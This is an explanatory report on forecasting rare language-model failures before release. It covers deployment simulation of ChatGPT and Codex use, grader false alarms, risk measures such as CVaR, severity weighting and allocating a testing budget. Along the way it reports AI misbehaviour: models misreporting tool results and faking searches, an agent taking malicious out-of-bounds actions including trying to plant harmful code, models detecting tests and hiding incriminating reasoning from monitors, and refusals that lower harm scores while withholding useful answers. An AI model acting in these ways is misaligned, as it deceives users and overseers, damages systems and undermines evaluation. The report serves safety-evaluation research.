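The forecast assumes that the line stays straight beyond the test and that the test includes the kinds of query that will cause the worst failures. The second assumption was safer in Jones and colleagues' experiments than it would be with real users, who are much more varied. For each topic, one model wrote all the queries from the same instructions, and the researchers divided these into test and deployment sets.

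Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. They used prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others, and the forecast was about 60 times too low. They chose this example because the error was large, but it shows that the method can fail badly even when the deployment is only about eight times the size of the test.

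A curve in the tail can cause such errors. If the highest scores rise faster than the line, the forecast is too low, and if they level off, it is too high. Schwarzer and Niekum also proved that even if the tail is straight, chance biases the forecast upwards when the method uses ten points. This may partly explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low.

The problem is more serious when a test contains no queries of a certain kind, because no formula can correct for that. Suppose one query in 100,000 is in a language for which the model has had little safety training, and the model has a 50% chance of failing on each of these queries. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing none of them. The tester in the worked example would still forecast a worst-query risk of 6.5% among a million queries, although about ten of those queries would each have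 a 50% chance of failure.

By the rule of three, a kind of query that doesn't appear in a random test of 1,000 could still make up as much as 0.3% of all use. Forecasting below that bound requires assuming that the unseen queries behave like the ones in the test.

Schwarzer and Niekum suggest changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, made the forecast, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast's error. To stop the model from becoming predictable by becoming worse, they allowed only adjustments that lowered an input's risk score. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, the training reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic WildChat prompts, a gentler version reduced it by a median factor of 3.3 for one small model. The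 training can't directly correct errors on kinds of input missing from the large set, so a developer would still need to collect varied examples.

Use also changes after release, as attackers find prompts that work and users find new tasks. Jones and colleagues didn't study such changes, but they suggest repeating the forecast after release with real queries. This would let a developer track gradual changes in use and see the highest failure probabilities rise before failures become common. It would work less well for a new jailbreak that thousands of people copy on the same day, because the first examples in the developer's data would already be attacks.

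## What does testing on real conversations catch and miss?

A developer preparing to release a new model already has millions of real queries that people sent to the old one. Replaying them with the new model gives a fairly good estimate of how often common failures will happen. It reveals much less about very rare failures, and it doesn't distinguish a trivial mistake from a disastrous one.

### How deployment simulation works

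Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this approach at OpenAI. Their method has five steps:

1. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
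4. Have a grader check every reply for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share it flags is the forecast. Freeze the forecast and the grader's instructions.
5. After release, use the same grader on real conversations with the new model, and compare the rates.

The study drew on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Another language model checked for 20 kinds of failure. Eleven involved harmful content, such as hate or encouragement of delusions. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

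Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind; those for earlier models were retrospective. The team registered the GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release in March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the actual rates.

### Forecasts and actual rates

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with one of OpenAI's usual tests, a set of difficult prompts taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. They looked at 13 cases in which the actual rate of some kind of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases (92%), and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%).

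The gap is less decisive than it looks. Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts concerned extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change. Only 4 of the 13 cases come from the blind GPT-5.4 forecasts. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts were right in 16.

Across 60 combinations of model and category, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of the correlation comes from differences between categories, since some failures are a hundred times as common as others with every model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation's forecast and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes GPT-5.2's rates would stay the same.

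The team had predicted that the simulation would beat the assumption that rates wouldn't change, and it didn't. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. But nobody knows before release which rates will change, and an assumption of no change is bound to do badly on the ones that do. The simulation is still useful, because a developer who assumes no change gets no warning of new problems.

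| Failure | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting what a tool returned | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Sexual content | 89 | 92 | 110 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

*Flagged replies per 100,000.*

The method did best in the first row, where it forecast a threefold rise almost exactly. Its largest error is in the last row, where its forecast for "calculator hacking" was 21 times too low. Calculator hacking means the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something.

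To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. The simulated and actual rates should have matched, so any difference came from the simulation. This difference accounted for most of the largest errors, and without it the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was running the model through different software from ChatGPT's, a mismatch it has since corrected.

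Such corrections make later forecasts harder to check. In its safety report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it couldn't fairly validate its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because the simulation had changed too much in the meantime.

The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has had one success. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the search would have found it before the model was released. This was a fairly easy case because the behaviour was common.

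According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, but the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. This limit matches the sample size of about 200,000 conversations from each of the three older models. A failure at that rate would appear once in such a sample on average, but if a chatbot sent 100 million replies a day, it would happen 500 times daily.

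### Whose conversations count?

Like a plain benchmark average, the simulation gives every sampled message the same weight, whatever its stakes. The sample also omits much of the use where stakes are probably high. It excludes conversations from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API (through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their products) and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It also excludes temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It therefore misses patients who upload test results and government departments that summarise case files through the API.

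Harm that builds up gradually is also hard to detect this way. The severe cases in *Who's in Charge?* typically lasted dozens of exchanges, but in the simulation the old model wrote all the earlier replies. The new model might have led the user further astray by then, or not at all. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several replies in a row and saw no meaningful improvement in their forecasts, but those forecasts predict how often replies are flagged, not how a conversation develops.

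Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that testers should assess reliability for specified users and conditions of use. Software engineers call this distribution of users and conditions an operational profile. An average over all ChatGPT users may describe a particular group badly. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of messages in most languages but on 5% in one language that makes up 0.2% of traffic. The overall failure rate is 0.11%, so the problem hardly shows, but speakers of that language encounter failures fifty times as often as everyone else.

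Sampling by message also gives heavy users more influence. Someone who sends 100 messages a day counts a hundred times as much as someone who sends one. A developer could sample users instead and get a different failure rate for the same model. That rate would also be valid, but it would measure how often the model fails for the average user rather than on the average message.

Users differ in what they need as well as in what they ask. Zhao gives the example of a company that might accept a chatbot for billing disputes only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of these conversations contain a serious failure, such as materially wrong advice. A test that estimates the rate at 1.8%, with an upper bound of 2.9%, would not be enough. Testing more billing conversations could lower the bound, but testing a million general ChatGPT conversations wouldn't help much, because even a sample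 that large wouldn't be representative of billing disputes.

Even the right group of users changes how it uses a model over time. In OpenAI's data, the typical category's failure rate varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next. Updates to ChatGPT's instructions during those weeks may explain some of the variation. Williams and colleagues suggest using only the most recent conversations, but these can't include what people will try once they have a more capable model.

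### When false alarms outnumber failures

Suppose a model misbehaves in one reply in 100,000, and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless replies. Among 100,000 replies there will be one real failure and about 100 false alarms. If the next model misbehaves ten times as often, the number of flags will rise only from about 101 to 110, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In general, if p is the true failure rate, s the share of failures that the grader catches and f the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags, then

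reported rate = p·s + (1 − p)·f.

When p is much smaller than f, the reported rate consists mostly of false flags. In the example, at least half of the flags would be real only if f were no higher than about one in 100,000. By the rule of three, confirming that would take about 300,000 harmless replies without a single false flag. Having people read the flagged replies would take much less work. Reading 101 of them would identify the real failure, but not any that the grader missed.

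OpenAI's graders must have false alarm rates far below 0.1% in most categories. The extremism grader, for example, flagged fewer than one GPT-5.2 reply in 100,000, so its false alarms must be at least that rare. But even if every flag were a false alarm, the forecast could still match the rate in actual use perfectly, because the same grader produces both rates. OpenAI acknowledges that its grader for fabricated facts, the most frequently flagged failure for GPT-5.4, has relatively low precision, meaning that more of its flags are false.

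For the nine categories that don't involve harmful content, the grader also reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. A fabricated fact counts only if that reasoning indicates the model knew it was false. A model that stopped writing down signs of this knowledge would therefore appear more honest even if its answers stayed the same.

### Public conversations

Outside testers can't see ChatGPT's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 WildChat conversations, which people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is surprisingly good for conversations that old.

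Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* Of their forecasts, 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. Testing on WildChat revealed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at close to its real rate, although the conversations were older than the behaviour.

The forecasts' errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely related to agents as in the other categories. A few extreme misses probably account for most of that figure, since Sheahan and Carroll report an average error of only 3.6-fold across the eight categories of misalignment. Still, WildChat contains little that resembles an agent's work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two messages from the user, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

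### Replaying an agent's work

Coding agents are harder to replay because they act on systems outside the conversation. One task can involve hundreds of actions, such as editing a file or sending a request to a server, and the result of each depends on the state of those systems at the time. Letting an untested model repeat the actions on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to forecast.

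Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the results instead, using about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. To test how realistic the simulation was, they showed a judge model the original run and the simulated one and asked it which was real. At first, the judge chose the simulated run only 11.6% of the time. After they gave the simulator the original run, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past results and read-only access to online services, the judge chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

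OpenAI later used the method on GPT-6 Astra, with a severity scale from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, records 34 flags at severity 3 or above for Astra on 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference is nearly four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

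A change in the models' reasoning is a more plausible explanation. The monitor that assigned the flags relied on the chain of thought, and OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information there. Astra also did better on tests of its actions, so it probably did misbehave less, but the true reduction could be less than half.

### Why difficult tests are still necessary

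Finding faults is different from estimating how often they cause failures. Zhao illustrates this with a 1984 study of IBM software, in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years. Removing a hundred of these would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many.

Scores on difficult prompts are therefore a poor guide to failure rates. GPT-5.2 produced harassment on 19% of the difficult harassment prompts but in only 0.056% of real replies. Difficult prompts can also understate the failure rate. GPT-5.4 never failed on the difficult prompts about non-violent crime but failed in about 0.011% of real replies.

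The 5,000-year faults matter less only if they do about as much harm as the others. When a rare failure could be catastrophic, a developer has to look for it deliberately. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance is about 10%, and even then a single flag could easily be a false alarm.

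Old conversations also can't show what a new model will do in situations its predecessor never faced. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra very hard cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went outside the challenge and took malicious actions, which in some runs included trying to get harmful code into open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. Replaying employees' ordinary coding tasks would probably not reveal this behaviour, because hardly any of those tasks put the model in that position.

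### Models that recognise tests

Difficult tests have a weakness too, because models can often recognise them. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test but misbehaves in 2% of all other cases. If it recognises 99% of the test cases, the measured failure rate will be 0.02%, a hundred times too low.

Replayed conversations are much harder to recognise as tests than conventional test items are. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations and task records into real use and tests. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the items in each of six groups of conventional tests. The conventional tests were often recognisable by obvious features such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it misjudged came from people trying out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork.

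The advantage was smaller for agents. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original runs. Several models produced those original runs, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which Astra or Sol showed such awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer severe flags.

Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of runs at its highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had observed were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

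Recognising a test can also make a model look worse, since it may act more recklessly if it believes that nothing is real. Astra often considered whether it was in a simulation during the UK institute's cybersecurity challenges, and the institute couldn't tell how much this affected its attacks. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that its targets are simulated, the attacks are weak evidence of how it would behave in real use. But it could also be wrong, and the institute notes that other developers' models have mistaken parts of a real environment for a simulation before acting out of bounds.

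Leaving out the runs in which a model mentions a test only partly solves the problem, because a model may detect a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for signs of this in models' internal activity. In every model examined, a simple classifier could use that activity to tell tests from other inputs better than chance, with a best AUC above 0.7. In the Olmo models, whose developers publish versions from each stage of training, the signal was present before any training to act as an assistant and grew stronger when that training began.

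## Which number should a risk-weighted evaluation report?

An evaluation produces a long list of graded outputs, which testers must reduce to a few numbers to compare two models. The choice of number can reverse which model looks better. The average loss weighted by stakes is probably the most useful single figure, but testers should also report a separate figure for the worst failures. Both figures depend on weights that people can reasonably dispute.

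### Five summaries of the same losses

Let an output's loss be its stakes if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. (If graders also record severity, the loss can be the stakes multiplied by the severity.)

The expected weighted loss is the average loss per output. Multiplying it by the number of outputs gives the expected total harm. Value at risk is a quantile of the loss. At the 95% level, it is the smallest loss that at least 95% of outputs don't exceed. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss among a chosen fraction of the worst outputs, such as the worst 5%. CVaR comes from finance, and Rockafellar and Uryasev's *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* presented a way to choose investments that minimise it. The exceedance probability is the chance that an output's loss exceeds a chosen threshold. The worst observed case is the largest loss in the test.

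For the two imaginary models, whose critical outputs have stakes of 10,000 and whose routine outputs have stakes of 1, these summaries give very different impressions:

| Measure, over a million outputs | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected weighted loss | 0.52 | 0.14 | B |
| 95% value at risk | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| 97% value at risk | 0 | 1 | A |
| 99% value at risk | 1 | 1 | Tie |
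| CVaR, worst 5% | 10.4 | 2.8 | B |
| CVaR, worst 100 outputs | 5,000 | 1,000 | B |
| CVaR, worst 10 outputs | 10,000 | 10,000 | Tie |
| Chance of any loss | 2.0% | 4.0% | A |
| Chance of a loss above 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.001% | B |
| Worst case | 10,000 | 10,000 | Tie |

The expected weighted loss can mislead because it lets trivial losses add up to a serious one. B's routine failures total 39,960 in loss, about as much as four critical failures. Someone who thinks that no number of clumsy emails is as bad as one wrong drug dose would reject that equivalence.

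Value at risk is 0 for both models at the 95% level because more than 95% of their outputs succeed. At 97%, A looks better because B fails more often. None of the three quantiles in the table would change if each critical failure were a thousand times worse. Chen, Shen and colleagues warn in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) that quantiles often understate tail risk for this reason. In a Pareto distribution, CVaR, the average loss beyond a quantile, is twice the quantile when α is 2 and eleven times the quantile when α is 1.1. Two models with the same value at risk could therefore have CVaRs that differ by more than a factor of five.

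Quantiles can also understate risk when tasks are evaluated separately. Suppose an agent does two independent tasks, each with a 4% chance of losing 100. The 95% value at risk is 0 for each task alone. But there is a 7.8% chance that at least one task goes wrong, so the value at risk for the pair is 100. A developer could therefore make the risk seem to disappear by evaluating the tasks separately. CVaR over the worst 5% is 80 for each task and 103 for the pair. The combined CVaR is never more than the sum of the separate CVaRs, which is one of the properties that make CVaR a "coherent" measure of risk, according to *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk*.

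A quantile is usually easier to estimate than an average of extreme losses, and it is finite even when the losses are so heavy-tailed that their mean is infinite.

An exceedance probability is easy to explain, but the comparison between A and B depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0, it is the failure rate and A looks better, while at 1,000, B looks five times safer. The measure also treats a loss just above the threshold the same as one a million times larger.

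The worst observed case depends heavily on the number of tests. Model A has a 5% chance of showing a critical failure in 1,000 random tests and a 99% chance in 100,000, so a developer could get a better result by testing less. The worst case is useful to a developer who wants to fix it, but it is a poor basis for comparing models.

### The cutoff matters as much as the measure

CVaR over the worst 5% adds no information to the table because it is the expected loss multiplied by 20. Fewer than 5% of either model's outputs fail, so the worst 5% includes every failure and some successes. Dividing the same total loss by a twentieth as many outputs gives a figure 20 times as large. Whenever the fraction CVaR covers is larger than the models' failure rates, CVaR ranks the models the same way the expected loss does.

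The calculation also needs care because so many outputs share the same loss. A has 20,030 failures, so its worst 50,000 outputs include 29,970 successes, and their average loss is 10.4. The 95% value at risk is 0, so averaging every loss at or above it would wrongly include all million outputs and give 0.52, while averaging only the losses above it would give 26. *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* describes counting only some of the outputs tied at the cutoff as splitting the "atom" of probability there. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* derives the measure's properties for such cases, which are common in practice because any finite sample of outputs can produce them.

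Over the worst 100 outputs in a million, CVaR is about 5,000 for A and 1,000 for B. This figure adds information because it depends almost entirely on critical failures. Over the worst ten, the models are tied again because both have at least ten critical failures. CVaR over a small fraction is also hard to measure, since a random test of 10,000 outputs contains, on average, only one of the worst 100 in a million. The tester needs either a huge sample or importance sampling.

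The best cutoff depends on the use. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, argue that medical or legal advice calls for attention to the very small fraction of responses that are worst, while the same caution in casual conversation or creative writing could make a model needlessly unhelpful. Their models let the user choose the fraction after training.

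An evaluator must also say whether the worst fraction is taken over all outputs, over the outputs for each prompt, or over prompts. Suppose one chatbot always fails on 1% of prompts, and another fails 1% of the time on every prompt. Each failure causes a loss of 100, and other outputs cause none. The worst 1% of all outputs have an average loss of 100 for both chatbots. Liu and colleagues calculate CVaR separately for each prompt and then average over prompts, which would give 1 for the first chatbot and 100 for the second. Averaging the loss on each prompt first, then taking the worst 1% of prompts, would give 100 for the first and 1 for the second. A tester who collects only one answer per prompt cannot distinguish the two chatbots.

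### Do tail measures change the ranking?

*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt to rank language models by their worst outputs, avoided choosing a cutoff by comparing the average of the worst p% of outputs for every value of p. If one model does at least as well as another at every p, it has second-order stochastic dominance over the other, and anyone who dislikes risk should prefer it. Model B dominates model A in this sense because the two tie over the worst ten outputs or fewer and B has the lower average loss over any larger group. The quantiles in the table don't consistently favor B.

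Real models often do better at some cutoffs and worse at others, so Nitsure and colleagues ranked them by how far they fell short of dominating their rivals. They tested 12 models on 5,000 instructions. For each output, they converted eight automatic scores to percentiles and combined them using weights that reflect what the user cares about.

Flan-T5, a Google model, came close to last. It was sixth by mean win rate, a common leaderboard measure that counts how often a model beats its rivals but not by how much. A model that is slightly better than a rival on 90% of prompts and disastrous on the other 10% has a win rate of 90%.

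This is good evidence against win rates, but weaker evidence for tail averages, because Flan-T5 also came close to last when Nitsure and colleagues compared quantiles. In a separate toxicity test of five models, rankings by quantiles and by tail averages mostly agreed. Converting scores to percentiles also discards the size of a loss. The most harmful output in the data gets almost the same percentile as the next most harmful, even if it is a thousand times worse.

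*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) used CVaR as its main measure of social harm. Eleven models each answered 901 sensitive prompts once. Three language models, two of them among the eleven tested, rated every answer from 0 to 1 for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliability. The study combined the three ratings on each dimension into a harm score h, then added up −log(1 − h) across the four dimensions. CVaR was the average of this total over the worst 5% of prompts, or about 45 prompts per model.

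The paper's main results don't support the claim in its abstract that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail. Among models whose averages are within 10% of each other, CVaR differs by at most 13%. Across all eleven models, the averages span a factor of nearly 14 and the CVaRs only a factor of 5.

Switching from the average to CVaR reordered only one pair of models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which swapped second and third place. Their confidence intervals overlap on both measures, so the swap could be due to chance. An appendix gives gpt-oss-120b and a DeepSeek model as an example of a reversed decision, but ranks them seventh and eighth on both measures. The choice of judges mattered more, since leaving out the Claude judge or the Gemini judge reordered three pairs of models.

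The worst prompts score as they do partly because of the logarithm. Raising h from 0.98 to 0.99 adds as much as raising it from 0 to 0.5, so the tail depends on small differences between answers that the judges already consider terrible.

*SHARP*'s results suggest that tail measures could become more important as models improve. The worst 5% of prompts account for 54% of the total for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model with the lowest risk, and 19% for Llama 3.1 405B, the model with the highest. However, the study used only one answer per prompt, so it can miss occasional failures.

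### What the guarantees assume

A measured CVaR or quantile is an estimate and could be too low. Some methods give an upper limit on the true value that holds with a stated confidence.

*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) uses such limits to choose a system prompt, the standing instruction a developer gives a chatbot. The method runs every candidate prompt on the same sample of user queries, scores the responses, and calculates an upper limit on the chosen risk measure for each candidate. It discards candidates whose limit is too high, and the developer can then pick the most helpful of the rest.

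In one experiment, the method chose among 20 system prompts under the requirement that, with 95% confidence, at least 92.5% of responses have a toxicity score of no more than 0.05. On new queries, the prompt with the most helpful responses failed this requirement, while the one the method selected met it. But the requirement covers only a quantile, so 75,000 of a million responses could exceed 0.05 by any amount. The method can also limit CVaR, which accounts for the size of those excesses.

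The basic guarantees require that the test queries are a random sample of the ones the chatbot will receive, that the losses have a known maximum, and that nobody changes the model after the test. Without a known maximum, no finite test could rule out a loss so rare and so large that it makes up most of the average.

Even when losses have a maximum, the upper limit on CVaR can be too high to be useful. Suppose a tester runs 3,500 random tests of model A, about as many queries as Zollo and colleagues used. There is an 84% chance that no critical failure occurs. If none occurs, critical failures could still make up as much as 0.086% of outputs by the rule of three, so the tester could guarantee only that CVaR over the worst 5% is below about 170, when the true value is 10.4.

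Chen and colleagues apply a similar guarantee to a filter on the model's responses. An automatic classifier scores each response, and the system offers only responses that score below a threshold. People rate several responses to each prompt in a sample, and the method uses these ratings to set the threshold. For each possible threshold, it takes the worst rating among the responses that would get through on each prompt, calculates the CVaR of these ratings across prompts, and adds a margin for sampling error. It then chooses the highest threshold for which this total stays within the target at that threshold and all lower ones.

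The guarantee holds even if the classifier often disagrees with people, but a poor classifier means the model has to write more responses before one is accepted. All three versions of the method kept CVaR within the target in experiments with 10,000 prompts. In those experiments, a standard toxicity classifier stood in for the human raters, and a deliberately biased copy of it served as the automatic scorer. The guarantee for the version that uses the least compute holds only approximately in a finite sample, a limitation the two more cautious versions don't have.

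Both methods lose their guarantee if users start asking different things. Zollo and colleagues offer a correction for cases where the mix of queries changes but the loss on any given query doesn't. They tested it on queries written to provoke harmful answers. The uncorrected limit on median toxicity was 0.00078, slightly below the actual value of 0.00083. The corrected limit held, but it was about 19 times the actual value.

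### Who sets the weights?

The calculations so far assume that the loss from each failure is known, but most safety benchmarks don't estimate how much worse one failure is than another. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished degrees of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for how they did so. The other 22 relied on their creators' own judgement or a language model's labels, or gave no reason.

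Critics can fairly object that such weights are arbitrary, since no measurement shows that a wrong drug dose is 10,000 times as bad as a badly reworded email. But an unweighted average also has weights, all of them equal, so it treats the wrong dose and the email as equally bad, which hardly anyone believes.

That reply is right, but it doesn't justify any particular set of unequal weights. Equal weights also have a practical advantage, because a developer can't adjust them after seeing the results. If the developer of model A could choose the weights, it could give critical outputs 100 times the weight of routine ones, and A would come out ahead. Publishing the weights before the test would prevent most of this.

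People affected by the same output can also weigh it differently. A mistake in an asylum summary might mean an hour of extra work for an official but deportation for the applicant. Yu and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers state whether they use the values of experts, regulators or the people affected, and that they base severity levels on earlier research or established standards. They point to the scales that security researchers use for software vulnerabilities and doctors use for injuries as models. Designers should also explain whether each step on their scale adds a fixed amount of harm or multiplies it.

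Yu and colleagues treat consistent disagreement between groups about how harmful something is as a finding rather than noise. Averaging can hide this disagreement. If half of a panel thinks a critical output matters 100 times as much as a routine one and the other half thinks it matters 10,000 times as much, the average is 5,050, which favours model B, even though half of the panel's weights would favour model A.

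Some weights are hidden inside a formula. In *SHARP*, the bias score gives 65% of its weight to how intense the bias is and 35% to how many kinds of bias appear, before any adjustment for explicit or overlapping biases. Abhishek and colleagues say that this weighting is a value judgement and that others could reasonably choose differently.

Evaluators can compare different harms by expressing them in money. Yu and colleagues combined benchmark failure rates with estimates of how often such failures arise in use and what they cost. Their illustrative estimate of a medium-sized platform's annual liability was around $10,000. But liability is what the company might have to pay, which can be far less than what the victims lose.

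### Testing the weights

An evaluator doesn't need exact weights if the conclusion stays the same across a plausible range. For the two models, the break-even point is a ratio of about 500, so people who put the ratio anywhere from 1,000 to 100,000 can agree on B. If their estimates run from 100 to 10,000, the choice depends on a disagreement about values that more testing won't settle.

This analysis should also account for uncertainty in the failure rates. If A's 5% critical failure rate came from five failures in 100 tests, the true rate could easily be 2%. A would then have 10 more critical failures than B in a million outputs instead of 40, and the break-even ratio would rise from about 500 to 2,000.

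Capping the losses makes an average more stable, and any scale with a top score does this automatically. But the cap also affects how much severe failures count relative to milder ones, which can change the ranking. With a cap of 1,000, B has the lower total loss, 49,960 compared with 69,980. With a cap of 100, A has the lower total, 24,980 compared with 40,960. A failure that kills a thousand people also counts no more than one that kills a single person if both are at the top of the scale.

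### Irreversible harm and refusals

Some people would refuse to trade irreversible harm against convenience at any ratio. They can set a limit on irreversible harm and compare expected losses only among the models within it. Abhishek and colleagues suggest using CVaR this way, to exclude models whose tail risk is too high. If critical failures do irreversible harm and the limit is 20 per million outputs, A is excluded with 50, however good it is at rewording emails, and B remains in the comparison with 10.

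A limit like this needs a margin for failures the test missed. Yu and colleagues suggest using engineers' safety factors and treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the rate in real use. With a safety factor of ten, the measured rate would have to be at most 2 in a million, and B would fail as well. Rejecting B may be right for a drug-dosing service, but only if people have a better source of advice.

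All of these measures can reward a model for refusing to answer. Chen and colleagues count a refusal as zero harm and point out that a model could then meet any target by declining every request. In *SHARP* too, a low score may mean only that a model avoided the question.

Suppose the developer of model B makes it refuse every critical question. The total loss falls from 139,960 to 39,960, so the model looks 3.5 times safer. But B had answered 990 of those 1,000 questions correctly, and users no longer get those answers. If each refusal causes a loss of more than 100, which is 1% of the loss from a wrong answer, the change does more harm than good.

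The harm from withholding a model's answer depends on what people do instead. A parent who wants to know a child's dose might lose ten minutes phoning a pharmacist, or might guess, which could do more harm than the model's answer would have done.

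## How should a limited testing budget be divided?

Even after a tester has chosen a measure and a set of weights, people can grade only a limited number of outputs. For model A, critical outputs are 0.1% of use but account for 96% of the expected loss. A random sample of 1,000 outputs would therefore consist almost entirely of outputs that together account for only 4% of the expected loss. A tester who can recognise critical prompts in advance can do far better by sampling them separately.

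### Neyman allocation

Stratified sampling divides a population into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. Let aₕ be group h's share of use, nₕ the number of tests it gets, and σₕ the standard deviation of the weighted loss within it. The estimate of the overall loss is the average loss in each group's tests, multiplied by aₕ and added up. Its variance is

Σ aₕ²σₕ²/nₕ.

One more test in group h lowers the variance of the overall estimate by about aₕ²σₕ²/nₕ². If this reduction is larger in one group than in another, moving a test from the second group to the first lowers the total variance. The best split makes the reduction equal in every group, so the number of tests nₕ should be proportional to aₕσₕ, the group's share of use times its standard deviation.

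Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. Neyman (1934) derived it in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* and described a survey of Poland's working class that adjusted its samples this way. Fienberg and Tanur (1995) describe a bitter dispute over who first found some basic sampling results, but credit Neyman's paper with turning the mathematics into real survey plans.

For a pass-or-fail test, σ is the stakes times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the failure probability. For model A, σ is 0.14 for routine outputs and about 2,180 for critical ones. Multiplying by the shares of use, 0.999 and 0.001, gives 0.14 and 2.18. Out of 1,000 tests, about 940 should therefore go to critical outputs and 60 to routine ones.

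The estimate then has a relative standard error of about 14%, compared with about 430% for a simple random sample of 1,000 outputs. Simple random sampling would need roughly 930 times as many tests to reach 14%. If the tester also uses the 940/60 split for model B, the difference between the two models' losses is about 4.5 standard errors, compared with less than 0.2 with two simple random samples.

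These figures apply if the million outputs are a sample of continuing use. If those outputs were the only ones that mattered, testing 940 of the 1,000 critical ones would leave only 60 untested, and the error would fall to about 5%.

Critical outputs may also cost more to grade. The number of tests of each kind should then also be inversely proportional to the square root of the cost per test, according to *Neyman allocation*, a definition published by Poland's statistical office (GUS). If a pharmacist's verdict on a drug dose costs 25 times as much as a check on an email, the best ratio of critical to routine tests falls from about 16 to 1 to about 3 to 1.

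### Estimating the spread

Neyman's rule requires σ, which depends on the failure rates the test is meant to measure. A rough guess is enough in this example because the stakes, which differ by a factor of 10,000, largely determine the split. A tester who assumed that both groups fail equally often would choose 909 critical tests and 91 routine ones, and the relative error would be 14.2% instead of 14.1%. Running 500 of each would raise it only to 19%.

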